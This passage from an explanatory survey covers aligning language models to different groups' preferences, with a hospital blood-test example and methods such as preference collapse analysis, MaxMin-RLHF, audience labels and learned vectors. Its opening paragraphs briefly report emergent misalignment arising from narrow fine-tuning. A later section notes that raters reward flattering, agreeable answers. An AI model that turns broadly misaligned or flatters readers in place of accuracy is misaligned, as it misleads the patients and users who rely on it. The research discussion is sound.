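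The toxicity gap between men and women may have been too small to produce a detectable gap in emotional awareness. If the two gaps had the same proportion as the overall effects of training on the two qualities, the toxicity gap of 0.035 would have come with a gap of only about 0.01 in emotional awareness. But size can't explain why the groups that differed in emotional awareness didn't also differ in toxicity. By the same proportion, their toxicity gaps would have been 0.08–0.09, and the researchers found none. Perhaps all the groups taught the models to be generally more considerate, which affected both qualities, while the groups differed over something more specific.

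The choice of models may matter too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and it tended to be worse in larger models. The largest of the seven models in the study of demographic groups had 14 billion parameters. All seven were uncensored versions, so there was less good behaviour for fine-tuning to remove. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama shows that size isn't a firm boundary.

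Studies conflict partly because they measure misalignment differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. They tested 8 models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small features of the training data also matter. Response length mostly explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once.

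The evidence leaves open whether training on a narrow group's preferences changes only the intended qualities, and whether ordinary style preferences can cause serious harm. Two measured qualities are too few to rule out changes elsewhere. A hospital should ask the original and tuned models the same fixed set of questions unrelated to health, and compare their answers for changes in tone, opinion and honesty. Repeating this at several points during training is worthwhile because, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

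### When a narrow group is the right one

A narrow panel can be better than a representative sample of the public when judging answers takes expertise, as it does with medical advice. An HbA1c of 7.8% is in the diabetic range regardless of what raters prefer to hear. If a large, balanced panel preferred answers that called it normal, adding more members of the public wouldn't help, but adding a few clinicians would.

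That argument holds for facts but is weaker for tone, length and the amount of detail, where clinicians are one group with its own tastes. In the study of simplified German, models trained on experts' choices could hardly predict which texts readers with intellectual disabilities would choose. A preference pair doesn't separate judgments about facts from judgments about style, so a nurse who picks response B because it mentions the diagnostic threshold also teaches the model to use B's wording, such as "severe hypoglycaemia".

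Ali and colleagues argue that expert knowledge should support broad participation, not replace it. This is persuasive for toxicity, since people in the targeted group may notice insults that others miss, but less persuasive for a diagnostic threshold. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a compromise, proposed by Kirk and colleagues, in which people can tailor a model within limits set by the wider community. Having nurses screen the candidate answers before patients choose applies the same idea.

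A narrow panel is also right when the audience is equally narrow. Nurses should rate a model that only nurses will use. The difficulty starts when other people use the model. Ryan and colleagues point out that developers may have a specific audience in mind, but anyone can adopt an openly available model. If a hospital puts its nurses' model on a public website, the public will use a model that only nurses rated.

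### Choosing raters and describing them

The most direct safeguard is to recruit raters who resemble the audience in ways that affect their choices. For a hospital, the relevant characteristics might be reading ability, first language and time since diagnosis, which may matter more than age or ethnicity. Raters within the same demographic group often disagree, so filling a quota for each group doesn't guarantee a range of views. A small pilot can show which characteristics are associated with different choices.

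Researchers often fail to recruit a balanced panel even when they try. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balance across age and politics, but only 4% of their participants were over 60, and people who called themselves liberal or fairly liberal outnumbered conservatives by almost three to one. The researchers also removed about a quarter of recruits for failing attention, speed or similar checks, which may have narrowed the panel further.

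Weighting can correct some of the imbalance, as it does in opinion polls. Suppose 40% of a hospital's patients are over 65, but only 20 of its 200 raters are. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, the hospital can multiply the loss by 4 for pairs from older raters and by 0.67 for the rest, which gives older raters 40% of the total weight. However, weighting reduces precision. By a standard formula, the weighted panel is only as informative as about 100 equally weighted raters, and an older rater's misclick now counts four times as much. Weighting also can't represent people missing from the panel, such as patients who can't use the rating app.

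Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale consider unrepresentative samples the easiest of RLHF's problems to fix, although a better sample doesn't make people agree.

Where the panel has to stay narrow, the developer can at least describe it. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI reported who its InstructGPT raters were, but that most creators of human-written preference datasets since then have not done the same. They recommend disclosing decisions at every stage of tuning. For a tailored model, a useful description would include:

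- how many people rated the responses, how the developer recruited them and how many dropped out
- the characteristics likely to affect their choices, in groups large enough that nobody can identify a patient
- the instructions they followed and the language they worked in
- how often they agreed with one another and with their own earlier choices
- who or what wrote the SFT examples and the candidate responses
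- which model, if any, stood in for human raters
- the intended audience, and any groups who haven't tested the outputs

A hospital choosing a model could use a disclosure of who the raters were to decide whether they were enough like its patients. But the patients will probably never read the disclosure, and it doesn't change the answers they get, so the hospital's comprehension tests should still include people from outside the rater panel, such as those without a diagnosis.

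## Pooling several groups' preferences in one model

A hospital worried that its panel is too narrow might add nurses to the patients who rate its answers. Suppose the new panel is 70% patients and 30% nurses. Patients still choose the plain HbA1c answer A over the technical answer B 80% of the time, and nurses choose A 20% of the time. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons, which gives a score gap of 0.49.

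Adding a third group may not change A's overall win rate. If half the panel were patients, 20% nurses and 30% family members who choose A 60% of the time, A would again win 62% of comparisons. A could also win 62% if everyone on the panel leaned slightly towards it. All three panels produce the same score gap and the same model unless the developer records who made each choice.

If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the tuned model writes A 62% of the time at β = 1 and about 99% of the time at β = 0.1. The table shows how often readers would get the answer they prefer.

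| Policy | Share of A | Patients | Nurses | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled choices, β = 1 | 62% | 57% | 43% | 53% |
| Pooled choices, β = 0.1 | 99% | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| A and B equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A for patients, B for nurses | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With a small β, the model nearly always gives nurses the plain answer. But matching the panel's 62–38 split is worse on average, because the model then gives many patients the technical answer and many nurses the plain one. Giving patients the plain answer and nurses the technical one suits both groups much better, but the model needs information about who is asking.

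### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes "preference collapse", in which a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the tuned model's answers. One cause is a small β, the weight on the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, a response that the reward model favours by 70% to 30% can make up more than 99% of the tuned model's answers. With no KL penalty, a response favoured by only 51% would make up all of them.

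The researchers are more concerned about the reference model, which can skew the result even with β = 1 and a perfect reward model. If A wins 62% of comparisons but the reference model writes it only 10% of the time, the tuned model will write A about 15% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually assigned one response a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. This comparison probably overstates the problem for an audience. A text's probability shrinks with its length, so two responses of different lengths will often have very uneven odds. The comparison also depends on exact wording, while readers care whether an explanation is plain and not which of the many possible plain wordings they get.

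The paper's remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. In theory, the tuned model then writes A 62% of the time, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Without restrictions on the bonus, however, the model sometimes produced nonsense, including one word repeated over and over, so the researchers limited the bonus to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference model.

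For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But the average response more than doubled in length, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, which suggests less fluent text. The outputs also became less diverse by the paper's measure. Even if the method worked perfectly, a hospital might not want it, because matching the split in preferences serves readers badly when the model can't distinguish between them.

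### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether the rater is a patient or a nurse. They proved that when such context is missing, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count, a voting measure equal to a response's average win rate against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common.

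Borda elections reward tactical voting. Suppose the hospital's data also include two answers, D and E, that are far too technical. Every patient ranks the answers A, B, D, E, and every nurse ranks them B, A, D, E. A beats B 70% of the time and always beats D and E, so its average win rate is 90%, compared with 77% for B.

Now suppose the nurses pretend to prefer D and E to A. A's average falls to 70%, B's stays at 77%, and the reward model scores B highest, although 70% of the panel still prefers A to B. Raters who know that their choices will train a model therefore have a reason to exaggerate. If the nurses really did prefer D and E to A, B would win only if D and E were in the dataset, so the developer's choice of candidates would decide the result.

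A vote also gives mild and strong preferences the same weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information makes an answer 1 point less useful to 80% of users and 20 points more useful to the other 20%. Including it raises usefulness by 3.2 points on average, but answers that include it lose four comparisons out of five. In the hospital example, the statement that 7.8% is in the diabetic range is similar, because it matters most to the few readers without a diagnosis.

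Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always correct this from pairwise choices alone, because even unlimited comparisons may not contain enough information to rank responses by their average value. The Borda ranking usually agrees with the ranking by average value if hidden context only adds similar random noise to every response. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences would increase the influence of people with the most extreme preferences.

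A developer can at least detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested these models on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. A similar drop after adding nurses would be a sign that the hospital's two groups want different things.

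### How much average satisfaction pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how far a model trained on pooled choices can fall short of the best average result. They define distortion as the average value users could get from the best policy divided by the average value they do get. A distortion of 3 means users get, on average, a third of the value that was possible.

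In one model, each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The sharpness parameter, s, determines how reliably users choose the response they value more. At s = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this limit when there are many possible responses:

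(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 5, the limit is about 2.5. Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can exceed this limit but never its square, about 6.4. If the policy must also stay close to the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

An invented example based on their proof shows how this can happen. Let s be 10, and suppose the data contain an excellent answer by a specialist, a passable one and an odd one. Of every 1,000 readers, 999 value the specialist's answer at 1, the passable one at 0.1 and the odd one at 0. The remaining reader values the odd answer at 1 and the other two at 0.

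Most pairs in the data include the specialist's answer, which almost always wins. The passable answer beats it about 6 times in 10,000. The odd answer beats it about 10 times in 10,000, because the one reader who likes the odd answer reliably picks it. The reward model therefore scores the odd answer higher than the passable one, although readers comparing the two directly would choose the passable answer 73% of the time. If the reference model almost never writes anything as good as the specialist's answer, training moves the policy towards the odd answer, and readers get about a hundredth of the value they would have got from the passable one.

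This case is deliberately extreme, and the paper doesn't measure the distortion of any real model. Its definition of distortion also assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's, which is open to dispute. Still, the practical lesson is that a hospital should compare answers its model could produce against each other, not only against a specialist's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's worst case is when all the compared responses come from the reference model.

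They recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which other researchers developed earlier. It uses a win rate for each pair of responses instead of a score for each response, and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time. Its worst case equals the unavoidable limit, even with a KL constraint. However, this guarantee applies to average value, not to any particular group. With only A and B available and no KL constraint, the resulting policy would always produce A, because A wins 62% of comparisons.

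### When readers accept more than one answer

A forced choice between A and B doesn't show whether a reader would have been happy with both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people in Malaysia accept as many responses as they liked. There were twenty participants, and three of them judged three responses to each of 107 prompts on topics such as language, religion and work.

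On 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. The researchers give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A reward model designed to have one winner would rank one date above the other, although both are reasonable answers.

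Picking a single winner also exaggerated the differences in support. The response in the first position won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14. But a majority accepted the first on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73.

The 79% is weaker evidence of plural values than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of responses. If they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. So the 79% mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and doesn't show that Malaysia's ethnic or regional groups wanted different ones.

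The raters' written reasons are more informative. On the use of Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and workplace norms. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model on these judgments, so their effect on a tuned model is unknown.

Patients and nurses at the hospital who seem opposed when choosing between two responses might both accept a third. Letting raters mark each response as acceptable or not would help find it.

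### Putting the worst-served group first

Suppose there is such an answer, F, which explains in plain words that 7.8% is in the diabetic range and above the usual target. Patients score A at 1.39, F at 0.9 and B at 0. Nurses score B at 1.39, F at 0.9 and A at 0. A has the highest average score on this panel, 0.97 compared with 0.90 for F, even though nurses score it at 0. Maximising the lowest group's score would select F instead, lowering the patients' score by 0.49 and raising the nurses' by 0.9.

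MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way. It trains a reward model for each group and then trains the policy to maximise the lowest of the groups' rewards. Its developers reported large gains for minority groups without harm to the majority. But the method needs an answer like F. If only A and B are available, the best it can do is write each half the time, which gives everyone the wrong answer half the time.

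MaxMin-RLHF also has to compare scores between groups, and the Bradley–Terry model provides no basis for doing so. Adding 2 to all the nurses' scores wouldn't change any predicted choice, but patients would then have the lowest score for every answer, and MaxMin-RLHF would always write A, the answer patients score highest. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group's scores, and that choice can determine which group benefits.

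Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to DPO, so it does not need separate reward models. During training, it tracks each group's loss and gives more weight to pairs from the group with the highest loss. Ramesh and colleagues reported better results for the worst-served groups on opinion survey data.

A high loss can also mean that a group's choices are hard to predict. The lowest average loss a model can reach is 0.50 for a group that prefers one answer 80% of the time, and 0.69 for a group that chooses at random. The method could therefore keep giving more weight to noise. In the study of simplified German, readers with intellectual disabilities agreed with one another about as often as expected by chance. Giving their choices extra weight would have reduced what the model learned from other groups without helping these readers.

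Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, compared several ways of combining groups' rewards. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and treated countries in an international opinion survey as the groups. They warn that maximising the lowest reward may be too conservative and limit overall performance.

Their alternative gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far, and switches to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal. They report that it treated groups more evenly than the other methods while keeping competitive average scores, which matter because a model can also serve every group equally badly. The rewards came from small models that predicted each country's survey answers, so no one from those countries judged the results.

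### Finding groups that nobody recorded

All these methods require knowing which group each rater belongs to. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, try to infer the groups from the raters' choices. They start with several copies of the model and estimate how well each copy explains each rater's choices. They then train every copy with DPO, giving most weight to the raters it probably represents, and repeat the estimation and training.

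One method combines the copies into a single policy by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the score it would get from its own best policy minus the score it gets from the shared one. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its regret unchanged, which avoids MaxMin-RLHF's problem with the zero point. Groups with a wider range of scores can still have more influence.

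The researchers tested the method on simulated raters whose choices followed survey results from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the copies at random. In a test with simulated personalities, the largest regret was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for DPO and 6.26 for a random copy. To get these improvements, the researchers had to train several models and then another to combine them. On the country data, the separate copies were barely more accurate at predicting choices than one ordinary DPO model (73.5% on average, compared with 73.0%).

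If each person makes only one choice between two responses, even an unlimited number of people may not reveal the groups. Suppose half the readers prefer a plain answer to a moderately technical one 80% of the time, and prefer the moderately technical one to a highly technical one just as often. The other half have exactly the opposite preferences. Every pair then splits 50–50 overall, as it would if no reader had a preference.

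Asking readers to choose among all three answers reveals the division. Under the Bradley–Terry model's extension to three options, they would choose the middling answer only 19% of the time, compared with 33% if they were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues use a result from econometrics to show that three-way choices can identify the whole distribution of preferences, provided there are unlimited raters, the responses vary enough and the scores are a weighted sum of known features.

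The practical gain was smaller. In the personality test, each simulated person made one choice, and two of the three personalities had exactly opposite tastes. For those two, three-way choices raised accuracy from 52% and 55% to 58% each, but training with the true groups known reached 76–77%. Many varied two-way choices from the same person can also reveal that person's preferences, though more complex reward models need more choices. A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by recording whether each rater is a patient or a nurse.

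### Preserving the disagreement

A developer can also try to reproduce how often people disagree, without identifying groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the combined weight of the models that prefer a response equals that response's share of the raters' votes. For the HbA1c pair, models with 62% of the total weight would prefer A and the rest B. The developer then tunes a separate policy on each reward model.

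Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of reward models can come close to matching the votes. The number needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable average squared error. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so in practice they add reward models one at a time, training each on the errors that remain.

Tests of this approach used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four datasets with several ratings per pair, one of which had model-generated ratings. Sets of two to four reward models matched the votes better than a single model could by always siding with the majority. The gains tapered off after about six models.

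That comparison is easy to win, because an ordinary reward model with a score gap of 0.49 already predicts the 62–38 split. The set of reward models becomes useful when training begins, because a single policy with a small β will almost always write A, while separate policies can preserve both answers. The hospital would have to collect several votes on each pair, tune and store several models, and decide which one answers each reader. The reward models also may not correspond to real groups, since one might match nurses' preferences about blood tests and patients' preferences about diet.

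### What a shared model owes its readers

The choice among these methods depends partly on what a fair model should do. In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralism, which Wu and Bodhwani use to organise their survey. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views on a question. A steerable model follows a perspective that someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in the target population would.

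Overton pluralism keeps minority views visible, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and readers who want one clear explanation may get several. Steerable pluralism could give patients and nurses different answers, but the model may respond to a label such as "nurse" with a stereotype, or tell people only what their group already believes.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but less so for answering a patient, who has little reason to want the style of their test result chosen at random. Wu and Bodhwani also show that a model can match the overall distribution and still be wrong for every group. In their hypothetical example, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but the model swaps the two rates. The actual and predicted overall rates are both 50%.

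Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed equal approval as a standard for politically neutral AI. On a controversial question, people on each side should approve of the answer equally often, and as often as possible. The second condition matters because an answer that everyone rejects also has equal approval. This standard favors an answer like F over alternating between A and B, and it doesn't require the two sides to agree on the issue.

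But approval isn't evidence of truth. If one side rejects a well-established fact, an accurate answer may get less approval from that side, and a vaguer one may come closer to equal approval. The standard also gives each side a reason to withhold approval until the answer moves toward its view. It therefore seems better suited to disputes about values than to questions with a known answer.

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan propose that every tailored model, whatever anyone prefers, should pursue competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Preferences can then shape language, tone and the many legitimate trade-offs between values. Their main argument is that people say they want accurate and honest AI but often reward agreement, confidence and polish when they rate answers.

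They hold that a model must not be dishonest, even for the user's benefit. For example, it shouldn't exaggerate how well a treatment works, even if that would persuade more patients to take it. On their view, a hospital could let patients choose between plain and technical explanations, but not let them vote for one that called 7.8% normal.

Critics can object that the floor also reflects somebody's values, and that a few developers would impose it on everyone. Kazeev and Phan answer that each part of the floor has a standard that doesn't depend on people's approval, such as forecasting scores for accuracy. This answer is convincing for the diabetic threshold but less so for lawfulness, since some governments require models to endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan accept that developers in those countries must obey or leave the market.

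Even a rule requiring honesty needs interpretation. Kazeev and Phan forbid answers that are "strategically incomplete" in order to win approval, but allow a model to give information in stages, as an honest clinician would. Patients preferred Response A, which never mentions that 7.8% is in the diabetic range. Patients and nurses could well disagree about whether that omission is gentle staging or dishonest.

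## Telling one model which audience it is writing for

An audience label identifies who is asking, so that the model can give plain answers to patients and technical ones to nurses. The label can be a few words before the question, such as "Audience: nurse", or a set of learned numbers that represents the group. The developer has to provide the label both in training and in use.

Adding an audience label changes what the model learns from p(response | prompt) to p(response | prompt, audience). This needs no new training method, since RLHF and DPO can treat the label as part of the prompt. The patients' and nurses' choices about the HbA1c question then belong to two different prompts and no longer conflict. The best-fitting score gap between the plain answer A and the technical answer B becomes 1.39 for patients and −1.39 for nurses, instead of 0.49 for everyone.

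Suppose again that the reference model writes A and B equally often. With β = 1, the ideal labelled policy gives patients A 80% of the time and nurses B 80% of the time, so readers in each group get the answer they prefer 68% of the time. With β = 0.1, that share rises to 80%.

With the label, the best guess about the mixed panel's choices is also right 80% of the time, up from 62% without it. Real audiences can differ from one another far less than these invented ones do.

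### Reddit communities as labels

*COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) used the names of Reddit communities as audience labels. Its method, community preference optimisation (ComPO), learns from the votes members give to comments.

Early comments tend to collect more votes, so the researchers paired two comments only if the later one had at least twice as many votes. They used the later comment as the preferred response and the earlier one as the rejected response. This rule reduces the advantage of posting early, but it also discards every case in which the earlier comment was better.

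The ComPRed dataset has about 1.37 million training pairs of comments from 187 communities. It includes only posts that ask a question and at most five pairs from each thread, and it excludes pairs in which one comment has more than five times as many sentences as the other. Just over half the pairs come from communities about gender and sexuality, and the rest from communities about politics, finance, science and history.

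Kumar and colleagues put the community's name in front of each question, then trained Llama 2 7B with SFT followed by DPO. For comparison, they also trained a DPO model without the names. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more votes in that community. The last column of the table compares two answers from the model trained with names, one given the right name and the other given the name of a random community on the same broad subject.

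| Communities | Reward model accuracy without and with the name | Labelled model beat unlabelled DPO | Right name beat random name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7%, 66.0% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Science | 66.1%, 66.2% | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| History | 64.1%, 65.2% | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 63.4%, 64.2% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3%, 64.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% |

The community's name hardly helped reward models predict which comment had won. Two likely reasons are that people in different communities agree about much of what makes a comment good, and that the question often reveals the community anyway. Kumar and colleagues found that the labelled model was less likely to win when a classifier could guess the community from the question. But the effect was small, with the labelled model's odds of winning only 5–6% higher when the classifier gave the true community a 10% probability.

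The gains in the written answers were larger but still modest. They depended on preference tuning, because adding the name during SFT alone made almost no difference except in history. Answers were clearly worse with the wrong name than with the right one, especially in politics, where those written under the wrong name won only 41% of the time. The researchers didn't compare a wrong name with no name, so it is unclear which is worse.

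People also compared the labelled and unlabelled models on about 30 questions from each of eight communities. They preferred the labelled model's answer 46.5% of the time and the unlabelled model's 37.1%, with ties making up the rest. The lead was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. The human results were mixed for history, where evaluation with GPT-4 had shown the largest gain.

Only 58% of these judges used the community at least occasionally, and newcomers spent 5–10 minutes reading posts before they began. Judges also flagged gibberish in 14.2% of the labelled model's answers and 18.8% of the other model's, so part of the labelled model's lead may come from producing less gibberish rather than from fitting the community better.

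### Learned vectors

A written label only works for a group that has a name. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the label with vectors learned from each rater's choices. Each rater's ID is linked to ten vectors like those the model uses to represent tokens, except that they don't correspond to any words. These vectors are placed before the prompt, and a version of DPO trains them together with the model. Part of the loss uses a generic set of vectors instead of the rater's own, so that the model can also answer people it has no data on. A hospital could use the same method with one set of vectors for patients and another for nurses.

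In one test, Li and colleagues used data from ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They replaced the choices so that seven people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The tuned model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries.

The researchers count this as a success because an empty answer is the best one for a rater who always prefers the shorter text, but no real reader wants an empty summary. With DPO, a model learns which direction an audience prefers but not how far to go, as the experiment with bold headings showed. An audience label can make this worse because it separates a group's choices from the opposing choices that would have restrained the model. Each audience's data therefore needs its own examples of outputs that go too far.

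In their PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested learned vectors on the people whose choices had produced them. Participants rated four versions of Llama without knowing which was which: the original model, one given a prompt about the participant, one trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled choices, and one with a personal set of vectors for each participant. On a 100-point scale, they rated the version with personal vectors 5.8 points above the original and the pooled version 4.3 points above it.

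The personal vectors therefore added only about 1.5 points to the gain from pooled training, and the difference wasn't significant when participants ranked the models. Most of the benefit came from preferences that people shared. Kirk and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that pooled training can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. A label would help more when different audiences, such as patients and nurses, ask the same question.

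### Adapting from a few examples

A set of vectors is useful only for people or groups in the training data. A hospital that opens a children's ward would have to collect new choices and train again. Few-shot methods avoid this by training on many groups, so the model learns to infer a new group's preferences from a few examples.

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained a small separate network to predict how a group answers survey questions. It receives questions and answers with the share of the group that chose each answer, followed by answers whose shares are missing. The network learns to fill in the missing shares for one group after another, and can then do the same for a group it has never seen, with no further training.

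The researchers tested the network on opinion surveys covering 22 demographic groups in the United States and 14 countries, with 15 or 20 examples from each new group. Its predictions matched the groups' answers 7.1% better than the next-best method for the US groups and 8.4% better for the countries. When the researchers put the examples in a language model's prompt, its predictions matched the answers less well than with no examples. All the questions were multiple choice. The network could serve as a reward model for longer answers, but the researchers didn't test that.

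Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to written answers in *FSPO*. They put several of the reader's earlier choices between pairs of responses in the prompt and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to use them when answering a new question. Each choice has two possible outcomes, so four choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of reader, and eight can distinguish at most 256.

Learning to do this takes many readers, so Singh and colleagues generated over a million choices from simulated ones. At first the simulated readers were inconsistent. For example, one whose description didn't mention food might prefer vegan recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in another. The researchers had GPT-4o add details to a description whenever it didn't determine which option the reader would prefer, and this made the choices much more predictable.

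Fifty real people then made some choices and compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the adapted answers to the original model's 68% of the time, which is good evidence that training on simulated readers can help real ones. However, the questions were mostly about topics such as travel, and the study did not compare the adapted answers with those from a model told about the participant in its prompt.

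In another version, the model first writes a description of the reader based on the reader's choices, then uses that description to answer. For a hospital, this has a practical advantage over vectors because a patient could read and correct it.

### Separate rewards and separate adapters

RLHF can also use labels when calculating rewards. In GRPO, an answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with those of other answers to the same prompt. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) instead compare the score with the average of all earlier scores for the same audience, then divide the difference by that audience's standard deviation.

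This avoids GRPO's tendency to exaggerate tiny differences. If the audience's scores have averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, answers that score 1.01 and 0.99 get advantages of only +0.02 and −0.02. But the new method no longer accounts for how hard the question is. If four answers to a difficult question score 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, all four get large negative advantages, including the two better ones.

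Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO favours the majority because it mixes rewards from different groups. That explanation is doubtful, since the answers GRPO compares were all written for the same reader. The improvement may come more from a steadier reward scale.

The gains were modest. When a model had to pick which of four films a person would watch next, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%. The model's reviews were slightly closer to the reference texts on most measures. A language model judged them better for every group, but no human readers judged the results. Assigning people to groups at random removed the benefit, so the groups have to reflect real differences in taste.

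A developer can also keep audiences apart by training a separate LoRA adapter for each one and using the audience label to choose which adapter to load, instead of putting the label in the prompt. The developer can then update the nurses' version without changing the patients'. However, each adapter learns only from its own group's data. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, separate adapters trained on 15 or 20 examples matched groups better than prompts did, but not as well as the network that had learned from many groups. The PRISM-X results suggest that patients and nurses would share many preferences, which separate adapters would have to learn twice.

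*Personalized Soups* (2023) trains one model for each preference and merges the models' weights when someone needs a combination. With ten either-or choices, such as brief or detailed, this takes 20 models instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations. The developer still has to know in advance which preferences matter, which Li and colleagues criticise along with the cost of training several models.

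### Labels compared with prompts

A developer can also name the audience in the prompt of a model that has had no special training. Three studies compared this with tuning.

| Study | What the prompt contained | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A simulated rater's true preference | Learned vectors won 70% of comparisons with the prompt | GPT-4 |
| Singh and colleagues | A simulated reader's full description | Against the untuned model, the prompt won 90.9% of the time and the best tuned version 90.3% | A language model |
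| Kirk and colleagues | A real person's demographic details, sometimes with a summary of their past choices | The first reply was the favourite 17.7% of the time with the prompt and 31.8% with learned vectors | The person |

Prompting did best when the description contained everything that determined the simulated reader's choices, but nobody has such a description of a real patient. With real people, prompted models did worse than even the original model, which was the favourite 22.0% of the time. However, the prompted models also wrote the shortest replies, and their disadvantage in participants' choices and rankings was no longer significant once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

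Language models predict a group's views poorly when the prompt gives only the group's name. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, asked four language models to predict how people in different countries had answered survey questions. When the prompt named only the country, the average error was 0.32–0.42, where zero is a perfect match. The error fell to 0.27–0.29 when the researchers divided each country by characteristics such as age and education, had a model write several viewpoints for each group, and averaged the predictions. This method needed no training on survey answers.

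These comparisons used models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models. A hospital with access to a leading model should therefore start with a detailed prompt and test it on real patients and nurses. Labels make more sense when the hospital has to run a small model itself, or when patients keep choosing answers for reasons nobody has managed to put into the prompt.

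### Stereotypes and wrong guesses

A model can respond strongly to a label without becoming more accurate about the group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing the labelled and unlabelled answers with what members of the group choose. For example, if nurses choose the plain answer 20% of the time, and a model writes it 62% of the time without a label and 25% of the time with the nurse label, the label has brought the model much closer to nurses' choices.

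They also recommend testing questions on which the groups agree. If patients and nurses both choose a plain answer about parking 70% of the time, a nurse label shouldn't change how often the model gives one. If the share drops to 30% with the label, the model is applying a stereotype of nurses.

Demographic labels seem particularly prone to this. In PRISM-X, participants' ratings averaged 52 out of 100 when the prompt contained only demographic details, and 59 when it also contained a summary of their past choices. This gap is larger than the whole benefit of the learned vectors, although Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the prompts as minimal. Age and employment status were evidently poor predictors of what a person wanted to read.

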